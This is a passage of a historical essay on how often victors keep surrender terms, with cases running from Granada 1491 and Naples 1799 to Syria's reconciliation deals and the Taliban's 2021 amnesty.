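The Germans largely kept their promise to the roughly 16,000 fighters who surrendered. The first transport left on 6 October for Lamsdorf, a prisoner-of-war camp in Silesia. The Germans sent women to separate camps or released them. They treated civilians much worse. The historian Norman Davies, quoted in British Poles' *The tragic fall of the heroic Warsaw Uprising*, writes that they sent well over 100,000 inhabitants to forced labour in violation of the agreement, and tens of thousands more to concentration camps. Some of those deportations took place in August and September, before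 the agreement, so the totals overstate the breach.

The Institute of National Remembrance's *Warsaw Rising 44 Battle for Poland* records that German squads kept burning and dynamiting Warsaw's buildings street by street after the fighters and civilians had left, until January 1945. In October they set fire to the Krasiński Library, where the city's librarians had gathered many of their oldest manuscripts, even though the German authorities were letting Polish curators carry out other collections.

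Warsaw is a discouraging case for anyone who trusts a victor to keep a promise because it is easy to keep. Leaving the buildings alone would have required nothing of the Germans, but they used men and explosives to demolish them while the Soviet army was across the river. The German army had some use for the ruins as a defensive position, but Hitler and Himmler also strongly wanted the city to disappear, for reasons that had little to do with advantage.

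The threat of retaliation seems to explain well why the Germans treated the fighters differently from everyone else. The Allies' declarations covered the fighters, and the Allies held German soldiers, but they had no comparable leverage over the treatment of Polish civilians. Red Cross delegates could visit prisoner-of-war camps but not concentration camps. Nobody could do much to save the empty city except promise trials after the war.

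Von dem Bach had other reasons to be generous to the fighters. They still held part of the city centre, and he wanted it quickly. Some Germans also hoped to recruit Poles against the Soviet Union. Neither reason explains well why Germany went on treating the prisoners as soldiers until the spring. The need for a quick surrender ended once the Home Army disarmed, and the recruitment came to very little. Von dem Bach may also have been thinking of his own future. He later gave evidence for the Allies at Nuremberg, and no court ever tried him for what his troops did in Warsaw.

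### The Syrian reconciliation agreements, 2016–18

Grotius thought a ruler could make a promise to his subjects more secure by also making it to a third party. During the Syrian civil war, Russia offered to be that third party. It had been fighting on President Bashar al-Assad's side since 2015, and its officers negotiated many of the "reconciliation" agreements under which besieged opposition areas surrendered.

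Under the basic exchange described by TIMEP, a Washington institute that studies the Middle East, the government recovered the territory and guaranteed not to detain the people living there. Those who did not trust the government could board buses to opposition-held areas in the north. Those who stayed had to "settle their status" with the security services. Human Rights Watch (2020) explains that they pledged to keep out of anti-government activities, and that the agreements were supposed to protect them from retaliation in return. Men of military age usually had six months before the army could call them up.

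Eastern Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, surrendered in March and April 2018 after a siege of about five years. Arab News' *Syria harassing ex-foes in former opposition zones* reports that thousands of people from the recaptured areas, particularly former fighters and their families, left for the north rather than live under Assad again.

Daraa, the southern province where the uprising had begun in 2011, surrendered that summer on better terms. PeaceRep, a research programme on peace agreements, writes that Russia offered more flexible conditions there than in Eastern Ghouta or the countryside north of Homs. Many former rebels joined pro-government units, some of them under Russian sponsorship. The Carnegie Endowment notes that they could keep their weapons, received security passes, and were promised they would not have to fight outside the province.

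The government soon broke the promise about arrests. Human Rights Watch (2019) documented that the security services had detained or disappeared 11 people in Daraa, Eastern Ghouta and southern Damascus, all of whom had signed agreements. They included former opposition leaders, aid workers, defectors and relatives of activists. Local organisations had recorded at least 500 arrests in those areas since August 2018. The 500 may include people who had not signed, and the number who had signed is uncertain, so the figure doesn't show how often the government broke its promise.

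SJAC, a Syrian group that collects evidence of war crimes, found that the authorities had arrested hundreds of people before the registration period ended, which makes those arrests harder to excuse. It also documented deaths in detention, including that of a man who had returned to Eastern Ghouta from the north within the amnesty period. Residents reported that the army called up some men before their six months had passed.

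Life could be difficult even for people the authorities left alone. Syria Direct's *Life after reconciliation marred by arrests, broken promises* (2018) describes a 25-year-old in eastern Daraa who could not enrol at university or travel to most of the province while he waited to settle his status.

Russia could see what was happening, since its military police patrolled the recaptured areas. It could also have put pressure on Assad, whose government depended on the Russian air force. Yet PeaceRep calls Russia a "false guarantor", and the Syrian Coalition, an opposition body with an interest in blaming Moscow, cited local sources who said Russian forces did not try to stop the arrests.

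Russia most likely didn't enforce the terms because that would have meant punishing the government it had gone to war to save. Its main aim was to recover territory without assaults that risked heavy losses, and it had achieved that once the rebels surrendered. Russia also wanted refugees to return so that it could present the war as over, and Human Rights Watch found that arrests made in breach of the terms discouraged them. But this evidently mattered less to Moscow than its relations with Assad. The victor's allies had also signed the surrender terms at Naples in 1799, and their signatures were no more reliable.

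Russia sometimes intervened, but when an agreement was collapsing, it tended to arrange another one. In 2021 government forces attacked Daraa al-Balad, a district of Daraa city that local people had controlled since the 2018 agreement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Sponsors New Settlement in Syria's West Daraa* describes another settlement, which a local committee and an army division led by Assad's brother reached with a Russian delegate present.

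The fighters of Daraa had kept more leverage than those of Eastern Ghouta, and some of them used it when rebels from the north advanced on Damascus in December 2024. These former rebels rose again and were among the first to reach the capital, and Assad fled to Russia.

### The Taliban's amnesty, 2021

The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had fought the Afghan government and its Western allies for twenty years, took Kabul on 15 August 2021. That day its spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, announced on Twitter that the movement had pardoned everyone who had worked for the old government or its forces. He repeated this two days later at a televised press conference. The president had fled and most of the army had already collapsed, so the promise was not part of a negotiated surrender of the capital.

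The Taliban had reasons to make the promise and to be seen keeping it. It needed civil servants to run the country, it wanted foreign aid and diplomatic recognition, and thousands of American troops were still at Kabul airport.

According to *A barrier to securing peace* (2023), a report by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), the Taliban authorities never published a text of their amnesty or any procedure for complaints. Nobody outside the movement therefore knows exactly what the amnesty promised. The Taliban leader told officials in December 2021 to respect it, but he warned in April 2022 that anyone who disobeyed it and tried to start a war would face a harsh response. Officials have since arrested many former soldiers on suspicion of belonging to an armed resistance group, but relatives say the real reason was the soldiers' former service.

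Between the takeover and the end of June 2023, UNAMA documented at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces, more than 424 arbitrary arrests and more than 144 cases of torture or ill-treatment. It included only cases with credible reports that Taliban personnel were responsible. Nearly half the killings took place before the end of 2021. Other counts are higher. A *New York Times* investigation cited by EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, found 490 people killed or missing in the first six months alone.

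The old security forces listed about 300,000 members, though many of the names were fictitious. The killings that UNAMA documented therefore come to perhaps one or two for every thousand real members. Many more must have gone unrecorded, but the Taliban does not seem to have tried to kill its former enemies as a group. So far it has kept its central promise, to spare their lives, for most of them, but it has been much less reliable in keeping its wider promise to leave them in peace.

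The Taliban usually answers that the killings were acts of "personal enmity or revenge". This is sometimes plausible. In November 2022, for example, a member of its forces in Faryab province shot a former policeman who had reportedly helped to kill his brother. But in most cases Taliban security forces had detained the victims before they died, which makes the explanation less convincing. UNAMA heard of some arrests of suspected killers but found little sign of public investigations, so the leaders either could not control their men or did not try very hard.

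The UN mission now publishes its figures every three months, and many recent cases involve people who had just returned from abroad. KabulNow's *UN Says Taliban Continue Arbitrary Arrests and Killings of Former Officials* (2025) noted that the authorities were targeting men returning from Iran. UNAMA's *Update on human rights in Afghanistan* (2026) warns generally about people whom other countries forcibly return. UNAMA's *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026) records that Iran returned a former army officer to Herat in April 2026 and that he disappeared the same day.

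It is often unclear who was responsible. The update of the same name for the last quarter of 2025 describes two men with links to the old government who were shot. UNAMA could attribute the shootings only to "unknown perpetrators". Afghan Paper's *قتل و بازداشت نظامیان پیشین همچنان ادامه دارد* (2026), which has the latest figures, describes two similar cases from July 2026. One of the victims had returned from the United States ten days earlier and was out with his family.

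| Period | Killings of former security personnel | Arrests of former officials and security personnel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 14 | 21 | KabulNow |
| October–December 2025 | 14 | 28 | UNAMA |
| January–March 2026 | 5 | 23 | UNAMA |
| April–June 2026 | 8 | 29 | UNAMA |
| July–September 2026 | 4 | 14 | Afghan Paper |

There were at least 31 killings and 94 arrests in the year to September 2026, far fewer than in the months after the Taliban takeover. The Taliban may have gained better control of its men. But many of the people most at risk have fled or gone into hiding, and monitoring has become harder. Since September 2025 the authorities have barred Afghan women, including UN staff, from UN premises. Relatives are often too frightened to talk.

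The Taliban cares enough about what outsiders think to argue with them. On the day UNAMA released its October report, Mujahid accused the mission of abandoning its neutrality (Pajhwok Afghan News, *Mujahid says UNAMA report presents negative image of Afghanistan*, 2026). A few days later the deputy prime minister, Abdul Ghani Baradar, also pressed the mission to be neutral (Rahmati, *Mullah Baradar Urges UNAMA to Remain Neutral in Reports on Afghanistan*, 2026). A government can improve its image by hiding abuses as well as by stopping them. In April 2026 the Taliban's supreme court stopped publicly announcing floggings, but UNAMA found that courts were still carrying them out, sometimes with few witnesses.

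Foreign governments have had little they could threaten the Taliban with for breaking the amnesty. The United States froze about $7 billion of Afghan central bank reserves within days of the takeover, before most of the killings, and Western governments have since tied recognition largely to the treatment of women. Another killing therefore makes almost no difference to the freeze or to recognition. Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025 despite the UN's findings.

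Some governments also have a motive to believe the amnesty is working, because they want to send Afghans home. The Independent reported that the United States ended legal protections against deportation for Afghans in July 2025, three days before UNAMA described the abuse of people returning from Iran and Pakistan. By October 2026, UN experts were warning European Union countries that Afghans they deported could face persecution (Rahmati, 2026, *UN Experts Warn EU Against Deporting Afghans*).

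## Terms overruled by a higher authority

Officers in the field agree most surrender terms, but their governments usually have to honour them and can want something very different. A commander who offers terms gets the fortress at once and spares his troops an assault, and he pledges his own name to the agreement. His government may then have to release soldiers who will fight again or spare rebels it had hoped to punish. Grant and President Johnson had this kind of dispute over Lee's parole, which Grant defended.

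Suppose a surrender spares the besiegers 1,000 casualties, and keeping its terms will later burden their government as much as 600 casualties would. The bargain is worth making, but by the time the government reviews it, the fortress has changed hands and the benefit is secure, so the government has only the burden left to consider. If the burden were equivalent to 1,500 casualties, the commander might still sign, because he would not bear it himself. The government would then have a fair complaint against him, but the garrison would have disarmed in either case.

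### Naples, 1799

In December 1798, as a French army approached Naples, King Ferdinand and Queen Maria Carolina fled to Sicily in the flagship of the British admiral Horatio Nelson. Neapolitan radicals set up a republic under French protection. The king sent Cardinal Fabrizio Ruffo to the mainland as his vicar-general, and Ruffo raised a large and unruly peasant army. Most of the French withdrew in the spring. On 13 June 1799 Ruffo entered Naples with help from small Russian and Turkish contingents. More than a thousand republicans took refuge in two castles by the sea, Nuovo and Uovo, while a French garrison held a third, Sant'Elmo, on the hill above.

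Ruffo wanted a quick settlement. His irregulars and the city crowds were robbing and killing people they took for republicans, and he had as much trouble controlling them as Montcalm had with his allies. A French fleet was also at large and might arrive first. He agreed to ten articles, which the Russian and Turkish commanders signed, as did Captain Edward Foote of the British frigate *Seahorse*. The main ones were these:

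- The garrisons would march out with the honours of war and lay down their arms on the beach.
- Everyone in the castles would be safe in person and property, and so would republican soldiers captured earlier.
- Each of them could either sail to Toulon in France or stay in Naples unmolested.
- The garrisons would keep the castles until the ships were ready.
- Four prisoners, including an archbishop and a bishop, would stay in Sant'Elmo as hostages until news came that the exiles had reached Toulon.
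- Nothing would take effect until the French commandant of Sant'Elmo approved.

The republicans had thought hard about how to enforce the terms. They would stay behind their walls until they could leave, and a third party would hold hostages until the republicans were safe. But the articles offered no protection if someone above Ruffo rejected them.

The queen read a copy in Palermo and scrawled her objections beside each article. She found it disgraceful to bargain with rebels at all. She called the honours of war "so infamous and absurd" that she could hardly speak of them, and complained that Ruffo had given hostages "as though we were the conquered". The rebels had asked a French officer, not their own king, to approve the terms.

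Much of this is injured pride, but she also had a practical objection to letting the republicans go free. She wrote that they would try again with better preparation, and that malcontents in Sicily would copy them, since there was "nothing to lose and much to gain". She wanted a reputation for punishing rebels to deter subjects who had not yet rebelled. For a government in that position, reputation is a reason to break terms and adds to B.

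### What the garrisons knew when they came out

Nelson reached Naples on the evening of 24 June and refused to recognise the agreement, telling Ruffo that it needed the king's approval. He also wrote a notice to the garrisons saying that he would not let them embark or leave and that they must surrender to the king's mercy. Ruffo refused to deliver it and said that he would give Nelson neither men nor guns if Nelson broke the armistice. They argued aboard Nelson's flagship, the *Foudroyant*, and neither gave way.

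On 26 June Sir William Hamilton, the British minister to the Neapolitan court, wrote to assure Ruffo that Nelson would do nothing to break the armistice. According to Ruffo's secretary, Domenico Sacchinelli, two of Nelson's captains also brought word that Nelson would not oppose the embarkation. The garrisons came out that day and boarded the transports, but the ships did not sail. On 28 June, after letters arrived from Palermo, Nelson had the transports brought under the guns of his fleet and put the leading republicans in irons.

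If both messages were genuine, they were literally true. Nelson did not attack the castles, and he let the republicans embark, but he had not said that the ships could leave. Censorinus's promise that "Carthage" would remain free had been literally true in much the same way.

Nelson gave a different account. He wrote to Earl Spencer, the head of the Admiralty, on 13 July that the garrisons knew he considered the agreement invalid: "The Rebels came out of the Castles with this knowledge." He had told his commander-in-chief, Lord Keith, much the same on 27 June. Word of his opinion may have reached the garrisons without Ruffo's help. They were also in a weak position, and Ruffo had reported on 19 June that many were deserting. But it is hard to see why so many people would have boarded ships for Toulon if they had known the ships were not going there. Around 19 July a prisoner named Amedeo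 Ricciardi petitioned Nelson from one of the transports. He wrote as though the capitulation were in force and Nelson did not know it was being violated. A prisoner had good reason to write that way, so the petition is only modest evidence of what the garrisons had believed.

The most damaging story about Nelson comes from *Two letters by Charles Lock (1799)*. Lock, a British critic who was in the bay in July, wrote that Captain Hood asked Nelson whether people would think it treachery to have "decoyed" the republicans aboard. Hood and another captain, Hallowell, offered to return them to the castles and then take the castles by force within a day. Nelson answered that he would follow his orders, and "right or wrong it shall be done". Lock disliked Nelson, wanted Hamilton's job and heard much of this from a friend who knew the officers. Even so, the proposal he reported would have restored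 what the republicans had given up.

The king arrived on 10 July, and his courts worked through the summer and autumn. They had about a hundred people executed in the capital, not all of whom had been in the castles, and let some lesser prisoners sail for France. Those executed included Eleonora Fonseca Pimentel, who had edited the republic's newspaper, and Domenico Cirillo, a well-known doctor and botanist. According to *Dr Cirillo’s letter to Nelson*, Nelson and the Hamiltons would not intervene for Cirillo unless he admitted his guilt. He refused and was hanged on 29 October.

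Writers often list Commodore Francesco Caracciolo, who had commanded the republic's ships, among those betrayed. He is a weaker example because he had left the city before the garrisons came out, and his captors found him disguised in the country. Nelson had him court-martialled on the morning of 29 June and, in a note printed in *Hanging Caracciolo*, set the execution for five o'clock that afternoon.

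### Whether Nelson was entitled to annul the terms

The best-known defence, made by Mahan in *The Life of Nelson* (1899), is that Ruffo had no power to grant such terms. The king had limited whom he could pardon in letters of 1 May and 17 June, and many of the people excluded were in the castles. Ruffo replied that he had been ordered to do the best he could for the king's service. The king's minister, Sir John Acton, answered that the written instructions overrode any spoken order.

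Mahan also argued that nobody had yet carried out the agreement. The ships were not ready when Nelson arrived, and the republicans still held their walls, so Nelson could suspend the agreement without taking advantage of anything they had given up. Hamilton's dispatch contradicts this. He wrote that by the time the fleet anchored, the leading rebels were already aboard the ships and others had gone home. But he was nearly seventy, exhausted and wrong about other dates, and the ships' logs support Mahan.

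This second argument can also be used against Nelson. If the agreement had not yet been carried out, he was free to cancel it, but the republicans were also free to go on fighting. He took possession of the castles in the way the agreement laid down and then treated it as void. His conduct can be defended only if the republicans knew on 26 June that they were surrendering without terms. The wording of the messages to Ruffo, and what Ruffo passed on, therefore matter more than anything in the king's letters.

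The argument about authority has a different weakness, which is that the republicans could not see Ruffo's private instructions. They had good reason to presume that he could make terms, because he was the king's vicar-general and led the king's army, and three allied officers had signed with him. Still, the terms forgave treason, and the judges in the cases of Lord Capel and Lee thought an officer's promise could not do that.

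Lock's account makes the king's reasoning look less principled. Captain Foote had separately given terms to the rebel garrison of Castellammare, along the bay. According to Lock, the king said he would honour those terms because they rested on British authority alone, and he did not want to discredit the British name. He did not feel bound by terms his own subjects had negotiated. By late August, however, a royal court was preparing to try the Castellammare garrison as well.

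### The French garrisons that July

Nelson and the king did not object to generous terms in principle. Sant'Elmo surrendered on 12 July after a short siege. Under the articles of surrender printed in The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, the French marched out with drums beating, their officers kept their arms, and the British squadron was to take them aboard until ships could carry them to France. French surgeons would look after the sick. The sixth article required the garrison to hand over every subject of the Neapolitan king.

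Two more French garrisons surrendered before the end of the month. At Capua, the soldiers agreed not to serve again until exchanged, in terms also printed in The Gazette. At Gaeta, which the allies had only blockaded, the French kept their muskets and did not become prisoners of war. The Gazette records that Nelson himself signed the Gaeta agreement with Acton. Both agreements again left the Neapolitans behind.

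The three garrisons held more than 5,000 soldiers from France, which was still at war with Britain. They were surely more dangerous than a few hundred lawyers, doctors and minor nobles. But France could retaliate if anyone mistreated them, and it had other garrisons that the allies wanted to surrender. The Neapolitan republic no longer existed, so it could not retaliate and had no garrisons left to surrender.

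When Sant'Elmo surrendered, the republicans also lost the hostages that the French commandant, Méjan, had held as security for their voyage. Méjan now had to get his own garrison home, and he settled for terms that protected only his men.

### Bailén, 1808

In the summer of 1808 two French armies in Spain and Portugal surrendered on the promise of a sea passage home. Napoleon had entered Spain as its ally, then removed its royal family and put his brother on the throne. The country rose against him, and provincial committees called juntas took over the government. General Pierre Dupont marched into Andalusia and sacked Córdoba. On 19 July a Spanish army stopped him at Bailén, where he was caught between two forces and his men were collapsing from heat and thirst.

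In *A history of the Peninsular War, Vol. 1, 1807-1809*, Oman (1902) recounts that the French envoys hoped a second French division under General Vedel, which the Spaniards had not surrounded, could march back to Madrid. The Spaniards were inclined to agree until irregulars brought in a captured dispatch ordering the whole army back to the capital. General Castaños, the Spanish commander, saw that he would be doing exactly what the enemy wanted, and offered instead to send everyone back to France by sea. The Spanish army undertook to protect them "against all hostile aggression during their passage".

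While Dupont's envoys were bargaining, he secretly told Vedel to slip away. The Spaniards threatened to kill Dupont's trapped men unless Vedel came back, and Vedel returned with more than 9,000 soldiers who could have escaped. Castaños let the officers take their baggage home but added the words "according to the laws of Spain". He knew those laws forbade exporting gold and silver, so the French would lose most of their plunder at the docks.

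Oman nevertheless thinks Castaños meant to keep the main promise. But Castaños had promised a voyage across a sea he did not control, and Spain had too few ships for more than 17,000 prisoners. Lord Collingwood, who commanded the British squadron off Cádiz, said that no British representative had signed the agreement and that he must ask London. Castaños then signed six further articles with Dupont, agreeing that the troops could go by land if the British closed the sea.

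Meanwhile, the Junta of Seville was under pressure to keep the prisoners. Newspapers were printing stories of French atrocities, and some Junta members believed they did not have to keep their word to men who had invaded by treachery. When Dupont complained in August, Tomás de Morla, the captain-general of Andalusia, replied that the terms had always been impossible to carry out. He suggested that Dupont had known this and had wanted them only to make his surrender look honourable. He also asked what right an army had to insist on the terms after imprisoning Spain's king, an argument that Grotius had rejected.

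Britain then removed the practical excuse. The foreign secretary, George Canning, wrote that the agreement did not bind Britain but that, to spare its ally's honour, it would let the French sail home in groups of 4,000. Neither the Junta nor the Central Junta that replaced it did anything. *Battle of Bailén*, a French account, blames England for urging the Spaniards to refuse. Oman's version is more convincing here because he describes the correspondence and worked from the British official papers.

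The Spaniards did send Dupont, his generals and his staff home, where Napoleon had Dupont arrested. The ordinary soldiers went to prison hulks in the Bay of Cádiz. In 1809 the authorities began moving many of them to Cabrera, a nearly barren island south of Mallorca, where food often ran out. Oman writes that more than half the prisoners there died of cold, disease and hunger. The survivors went home in 1814.

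### The Convention of Cintra, 1808

Sir Arthur Wellesley, later the Duke of Wellington, landed in Portugal in August 1808 and defeated General Junot's French army at Vimeiro on the 21st. Two senior officers, Sir Harry Burrard and then Sir Hew Dalrymple, arrived within a day of each other to take over from him. Junot offered to leave Portugal. Under the resulting agreement, known as the Convention of Cintra, British ships would carry his whole army to France with its guns, horses and baggage. His men would not be prisoners and could fight again at once.

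Wellesley disliked some of the details but thought the bargain sound. Junot still held Lisbon and its forts, and the border fortresses of Elvas and Almeida, and the effort to capture them could have lasted into the winter. The French also held some 6,000 disarmed Spanish soldiers on hulks off Lisbon, within range of the city's guns.

The Portuguese were furious. Nobody had consulted their commander, and the French were packing church silver and royal property into their baggage until a joint commission made them return some of it. In Britain, newspapers attacked the generals and Wordsworth wrote a long pamphlet against the agreement. A court of inquiry examined Dalrymple, Burrard and Wellesley in November and December. Its seven members approved the convention by four votes to three, but the king formally disapproved of it, and Dalrymple never commanded in the field again.

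Even so, the British carried out the agreement. About 26,000 French soldiers reached home that autumn. Many were back in Spain by the new year, and some joined the pursuit of Sir John Moore's British army to Corunna.

| | Bailén | Cintra |
|---|---|---|
| French troops | About 17,600 | About 26,000 |
| Weapons | Given up at the surrender | Taken home |
| Ships | Spain had too few, and Britain controlled the sea | Britain supplied them |
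| What the French still held | Vedel's division could have escaped | Lisbon, its forts and two border fortresses |
| Who decided | Spanish juntas, over several months | Generals on the spot |
| Outcome | Only Dupont, his generals and staff soon went home | The army went home |

The need for ships explains the delay at Bailén, but it stopped being the main obstacle once Canning consented. The disadvantage of keeping the promise does not explain the difference either, since both victors would be returning an army to Napoleon, and Britain returned the larger one. Junot had more to bargain with than Dupont and kept his weapons throughout, which helps to explain why he got better terms. But his men were helpless once they were aboard British transports, and the British could have taken them to Portsmouth instead of France.

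Timing probably mattered more. Dalrymple's report reached London in mid-September, when the French were already embarking, so the government would have had to cancel the agreement partway through. The juntas held the prisoners in their province for months while anger grew. Britain also had a stronger reason to fear retaliation, because Napoleon held thousands of British captives.

The Portuguese, who like the Spaniards had suffered a French occupation, were the most eager to break the Convention of Cintra. They had little power to do so because British officers controlled the embarkation at Lisbon. At Porto, where the French garrison of Almeida was waiting to sail, a crowd found church plate in the baggage and attacked the troops. British and Portuguese officers had great difficulty saving them.

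The British commanders had an advantage over Castaños, partly because their own navy objected to the terms before the final signing. The first draft would have let a Russian squadron in Lisbon harbour leave as if from a neutral port. Admiral Sir Charles Cotton, who commanded the British ships outside, refused, and the negotiators dropped the clause. He then made his own agreement with the Russians. Junot could therefore decide whether to surrender without the clause, whereas Dupont heard about Collingwood's objection only after his men had given up their weapons.

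### The Nez Perce, 1877

In 1877 the United States ordered several bands of the Nez Perce, a people of the north-western plateau, to move to a reservation at Lapwai in Idaho. Fighting broke out, and about 800 men, women and children set off on a journey of well over 1,500 kilometres towards Canada. Colonel Nelson Miles caught them in the Bear Paw Mountains of Montana on 30 September, about 65 kilometres short of the border.

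Miles seized Joseph, a Nez Perce chief, during a truce, but the Nez Perce were holding one of Miles's lieutenants, and he had to exchange Joseph for the lieutenant the next day. Snow was falling, and Miles feared that Sitting Bull's Lakota might come from Canada to help the Nez Perce. On 5 October Joseph surrendered with a little over 400 people, while others escaped across the border. Miles had told him that the army would keep them in Montana for the winter and send them to the Idaho reservation in the spring. General Oliver Howard, Miles's superior, was present and accepted these terms. In 1879 Joseph said, "I believed General Miles, or I never would have surrendered."

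The army's commanding general, William Sherman, had already written at the end of August that the Nez Perce should go to some other part of the country, and that the army should treat them severely so that other tribes would not copy them, the same argument the queen of Naples had used. General Philip Sheridan, who ranked between Sherman and Miles, thought feeding them in Montana would cost too much. The army moved them to Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, where they camped on swampy ground and many caught malaria. In 1878 the government sent them to Indian Territory, now Oklahoma. Well over a hundred died in exile, many of them children.

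Howard later argued that the Nez Perce had broken the terms themselves, because the chief White Bird had fled to Canada during the surrender. But the government exiled the people who had stayed and given up their rifles. A better reason for hesitating to send them to Idaho was that settlers there wanted revenge for the killings that began the war, and a grand jury had indicted some of the men for murder.

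Miles kept pressing for the return of the Nez Perce as he rose through the army. He could write to his superiors and the president, but he could not order the return himself. Churches and sympathetic politicians joined the campaign, and in 1884 Congress let the Secretary of the Interior decide whether to send them back. By then the Nez Perce were no military threat, and returning them would cost little more than the train fare.

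In May 1885, 268 survivors travelled north-west. The government let 118 of them go to Lapwai, as Miles had promised nearly eight years earlier. It sent Joseph and 149 others to the Colville reservation in Washington Territory, partly because of the hostility in Idaho. Joseph died there in 1904.

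## Terms withdrawn years after the surrender

The army broke Miles's promise to the Nez Perce within weeks. Other victors kept their terms for years or decades before withdrawing them, and by then many of the signatories had died.

Unlike a promise of safe passage, a promise of free worship or secure land is one the victor must keep every year, so even a small yearly risk of revocation adds up. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the victor will find it worthwhile to revoke a promise, the promise has a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. The real risk varies from year to year, depending on who wants the land, who rules and whether the victor needs the defeated people.

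### Granada, 1491

Granada was the last Muslim state in Spain. After a ten-year war its ruler, Boabdil, agreed in November 1491 to surrender to Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile, and their troops entered the city in January 1492.

Granada's negotiators had planned for future rulers. The terms, translated in Milestone Documents' *Surrender Treaty of the Kingdom of Granada*, bound the king and queen and "their successors forever". Muslims would keep their mosques, judges, Islamic law, horses and all weapons except artillery. Nobody would have to become a Christian. A Christian and a Muslim official would jointly judge disputes between members of the two faiths. The terms also protected Christians who had converted to Islam, whom the Church regarded as apostates. For three years, the crown would give free passage to anyone who wanted to leave for North Africa.

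The monarchs mostly kept these terms for nearly eight years. The first archbishop, Hernando de Talavera, tried to win converts by preaching. Boabdil and much of the Muslim nobility left for Morocco in 1493, and Christian settlers moved in.

In 1499 Francisco Jiménez de Cisneros, the archbishop of Toledo, came to Granada and found Talavera's methods too slow. He imprisoned prominent Muslims until they agreed to convert. He also pursued the former Christians and their children, arguing that the Church had authority over them whatever the crown had promised. His church council warned him that he might be breaking the treaty. In December an attempt to seize a woman from one of these families set off a revolt in the Albaicín, the Muslim quarter. Talavera and the governor, the Count of Tendilla, negotiated an end to it.

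Cisneros then persuaded Ferdinand and Isabella that the rebels had forfeited the treaty. The monarchs pardoned them on condition that they accepted baptism, and most of the city did. Muslims in the nearby mountains rebelled in turn, and the crown had defeated them by the spring of 1501. In February 1502 an edict ordered all remaining Muslims in Castile to convert or leave, including communities far from Granada that had lived quietly under Christian rule for centuries. One stated purpose was to keep Muslims from drawing the new converts back to Islam.

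Even under Grotius's later rule that a breach by one side releases the other, the revolt in Granada does not excuse the crown, because Cisneros had begun forcing people to convert before anyone rebelled. The revolt also could not justify the treatment of Muslims elsewhere who had taken no part in it.

By 1499 the Muslims of Granada had lost most of their leaders, and a Christian garrison held the fortress above the city. Breaking the terms was therefore much safer than it would have been in 1492. The crown's gain is less obvious, since the revolts were expensive to put down. Cisneros wanted conversions for their own sake, and the monarchs evidently came to agree with him.

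Ferdinand did not do the same in his own kingdom of Aragon, where Muslims could worship openly for another quarter of a century. Landowners there, especially in Valencia, depended on Muslim tenants and did not want them driven out. This suggests that he did not act on religious conviction alone, and that a long-term promise is more likely to be kept when powerful people on the victor's side profit from it.

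The converts in Granada later bought some protection of this kind. In 1526 Ferdinand's grandson, Charles V, banned Arabic and traditional dress, then suspended the ban in return for a large payment. The suspension lasted until 1567, when Charles's son Philip II revived the ban and provoked a much larger revolt. Between 1609 and 1614, Spain expelled the descendants of its Muslims.

### Limerick, 1691

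In Ireland, the victor kept a promise to soldiers at once but let one to civilians lapse. William III had taken the English throne from James II, a Catholic, in 1688–89. James's supporters, the Jacobites, fought on in Ireland until Limerick was their last major stronghold. William wanted his troops for the war against France in the Low Countries, so he let his general, Godert de Ginkel, offer generous terms. The two sides signed them on 3 October 1691.

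The military articles let the Jacobite soldiers go to France with their arms and flags. About 14,000 chose to go, and the last large group sailed before the end of December. William was letting an army join Louis XIV, whom he was fighting, but he also got those soldiers out of Ireland without another winter of siege and could move his own army to the Low Countries.

The Jacobites also kept their side of the agreement, though they soon had reason to regret it. Library Ireland's *The Second Siege and Treaty of Limerick (1691-1695)* recounts that a French fleet sailed up the Shannon a few days after the signing, with 3,000 soldiers and arms for 10,000 men. Patrick Sarsfield, the Jacobite commander, refused to receive them and stood by the treaty.

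Under the civil articles, Catholics who stayed in Ireland would have the freedom of worship they had enjoyed under Charles II. Jacobites who submitted would keep their estates and would have to take only an oath of allegiance. De Ginkel's *The Treaty of Limerick, 1691* contains these articles and lists him and the two lords justices, who governed Ireland for the king, as the signatories on William's side. The signatories could promise only that William and his queen, Mary, would ratify the articles and do their utmost to have Parliament confirm them.

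William and Mary ratified the Treaty of Limerick in February 1692. They also restored a line, missing from the signed copy, that protected the property of civilians under the Jacobite army's protection in several counties. The Irish Parliament, which Catholics could no longer enter, did not confirm the treaty until 1697. According to *Treaty of Limerick*, an encyclopaedia entry, it left out the restored line and the first article, which contained the promise about Catholic worship.

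Irish Protestants had opposed the terms from the start, partly because they expected to gain land if the Jacobites lost it. William needed the Protestants' taxes and support. He had also been fighting alongside Catholic Spain and Austria, which gave him a reason to treat Catholics well, but that war ended in the same month Parliament passed its version of the treaty.

Parliament had already begun to pass the penal laws, a series of restrictions on Catholics. Acts of 1695 stopped them from sending their children abroad to school or keeping weapons without a licence, and in 1697 Parliament banished the bishops and the monastic orders. A law of 1704 prevented Catholics from buying land and divided a Catholic's land among all his sons unless the eldest became a Protestant.

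The official justification for the penal laws was security. From 1693 the pope again recognised James as the lawful king, and a French-backed invasion was a real possibility. But the laws also punished Catholics who had sworn allegiance to William. Sir Toby Butler, the Catholic lawyer who had drafted the civil articles, protested that the 1704 bill breached them. He was told that Catholics would have only themselves to blame, since they could avoid the bill's penalties by converting.

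*Treaty of Limerick* notes that the treaty saved the property of hundreds of Catholic gentry in the west and south-west, so the common claim that the English broke it as soon as it was signed is an exaggeration. Restoring an estate was closer to a one-off promise, largely settled once the owner had a court ruling or a pardon. But the 1704 law changed what owners' sons could inherit, and it gradually broke up many of the estates the treaty had saved.

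### The Huguenots after La Rochelle

The Huguenots, French Protestants, kept the right to worship for fifty-six years after they lost the power to defend it. Henry IV had granted them that right in the Edict of Nantes in 1598, along with access to public office and special courts that included Protestant judges. The edict was supposed to be perpetual. Henry also let them keep garrisons in many towns, under separate grants that had to be renewed.

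His son Louis XIII fought them in the 1620s. In 1622 he agreed to remove Fort Louis, a royal fort just outside the Protestant port of La Rochelle, but he left it standing. In 1626 he agreed to destroy it within a reasonable time, but again did not. La Rochelle therefore had good reason to doubt the king's word when it took up arms the next year.

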